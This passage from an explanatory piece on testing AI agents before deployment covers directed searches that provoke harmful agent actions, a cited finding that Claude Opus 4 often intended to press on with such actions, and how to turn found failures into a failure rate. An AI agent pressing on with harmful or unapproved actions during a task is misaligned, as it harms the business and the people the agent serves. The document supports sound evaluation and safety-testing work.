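| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Llama did the least damage because it often failed to finish its tasks. A tester who looked only at results would mistake this weakness for caution. The judge agreed with people on 93.75% of 48 runs, but GPT-4.1 produced all 48, so the judge's accuracy on other models is less certain.

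Newer models have replaced all nine, but one remedy is still easy to try. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to consider the context and their past actions before each step, the rate at which Claude Opus 4 intended to press on fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. The retailer could add a similar instruction without test runs, but it would need runs to find out whether the instruction helps.

### From failures found to a failure rate

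One run is enough to prove that a failure can happen, if someone confirms it. But the share of directed runs that fail is not the failure rate in normal use. Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks in trial runs until they reliably provoked the behavior, so the 80.8% average partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. AutoElicit's 72.5% is the share of starting points, not runs, for which a search of up to ten rounds reported harm.

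To estimate the rate in normal use, the retailer has to know how common each kind of request is. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of all requests and the agent fails on a share fᵢ of them, the overall failure rate is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose 1% of requests have a supervisor's note, and the agent mishandles 80% of those and 2% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.8%. If half of the test requests had notes, 41% of the test runs would fail. The retailer can count the notes in its old records, but it needs many runs with and without notes to measure the two failure rates. The formula also leaves out any kind of request that nobody thought of.

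Finding no failures is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. After 20 correct runs on randomly chosen requests, the retailer could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 14%. It can't calculate such a limit if a tester chose the requests, because the tester may have overlooked the dangerous ones. The retailer can test the search method, though, by planting faults in a replica and counting how many the method finds. If it finds nine out of ten, a search that finds nothing is more reassuring, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

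A directed search should take place on a replica because it is meant to provoke harm and can take thousands of runs. AutoElicit, for example, could need up to 3,610 runs, based on ten rounds for each of 361 starting points. The retailer can then try the few requests that caused problems on the live page, while software blocks the final approval.
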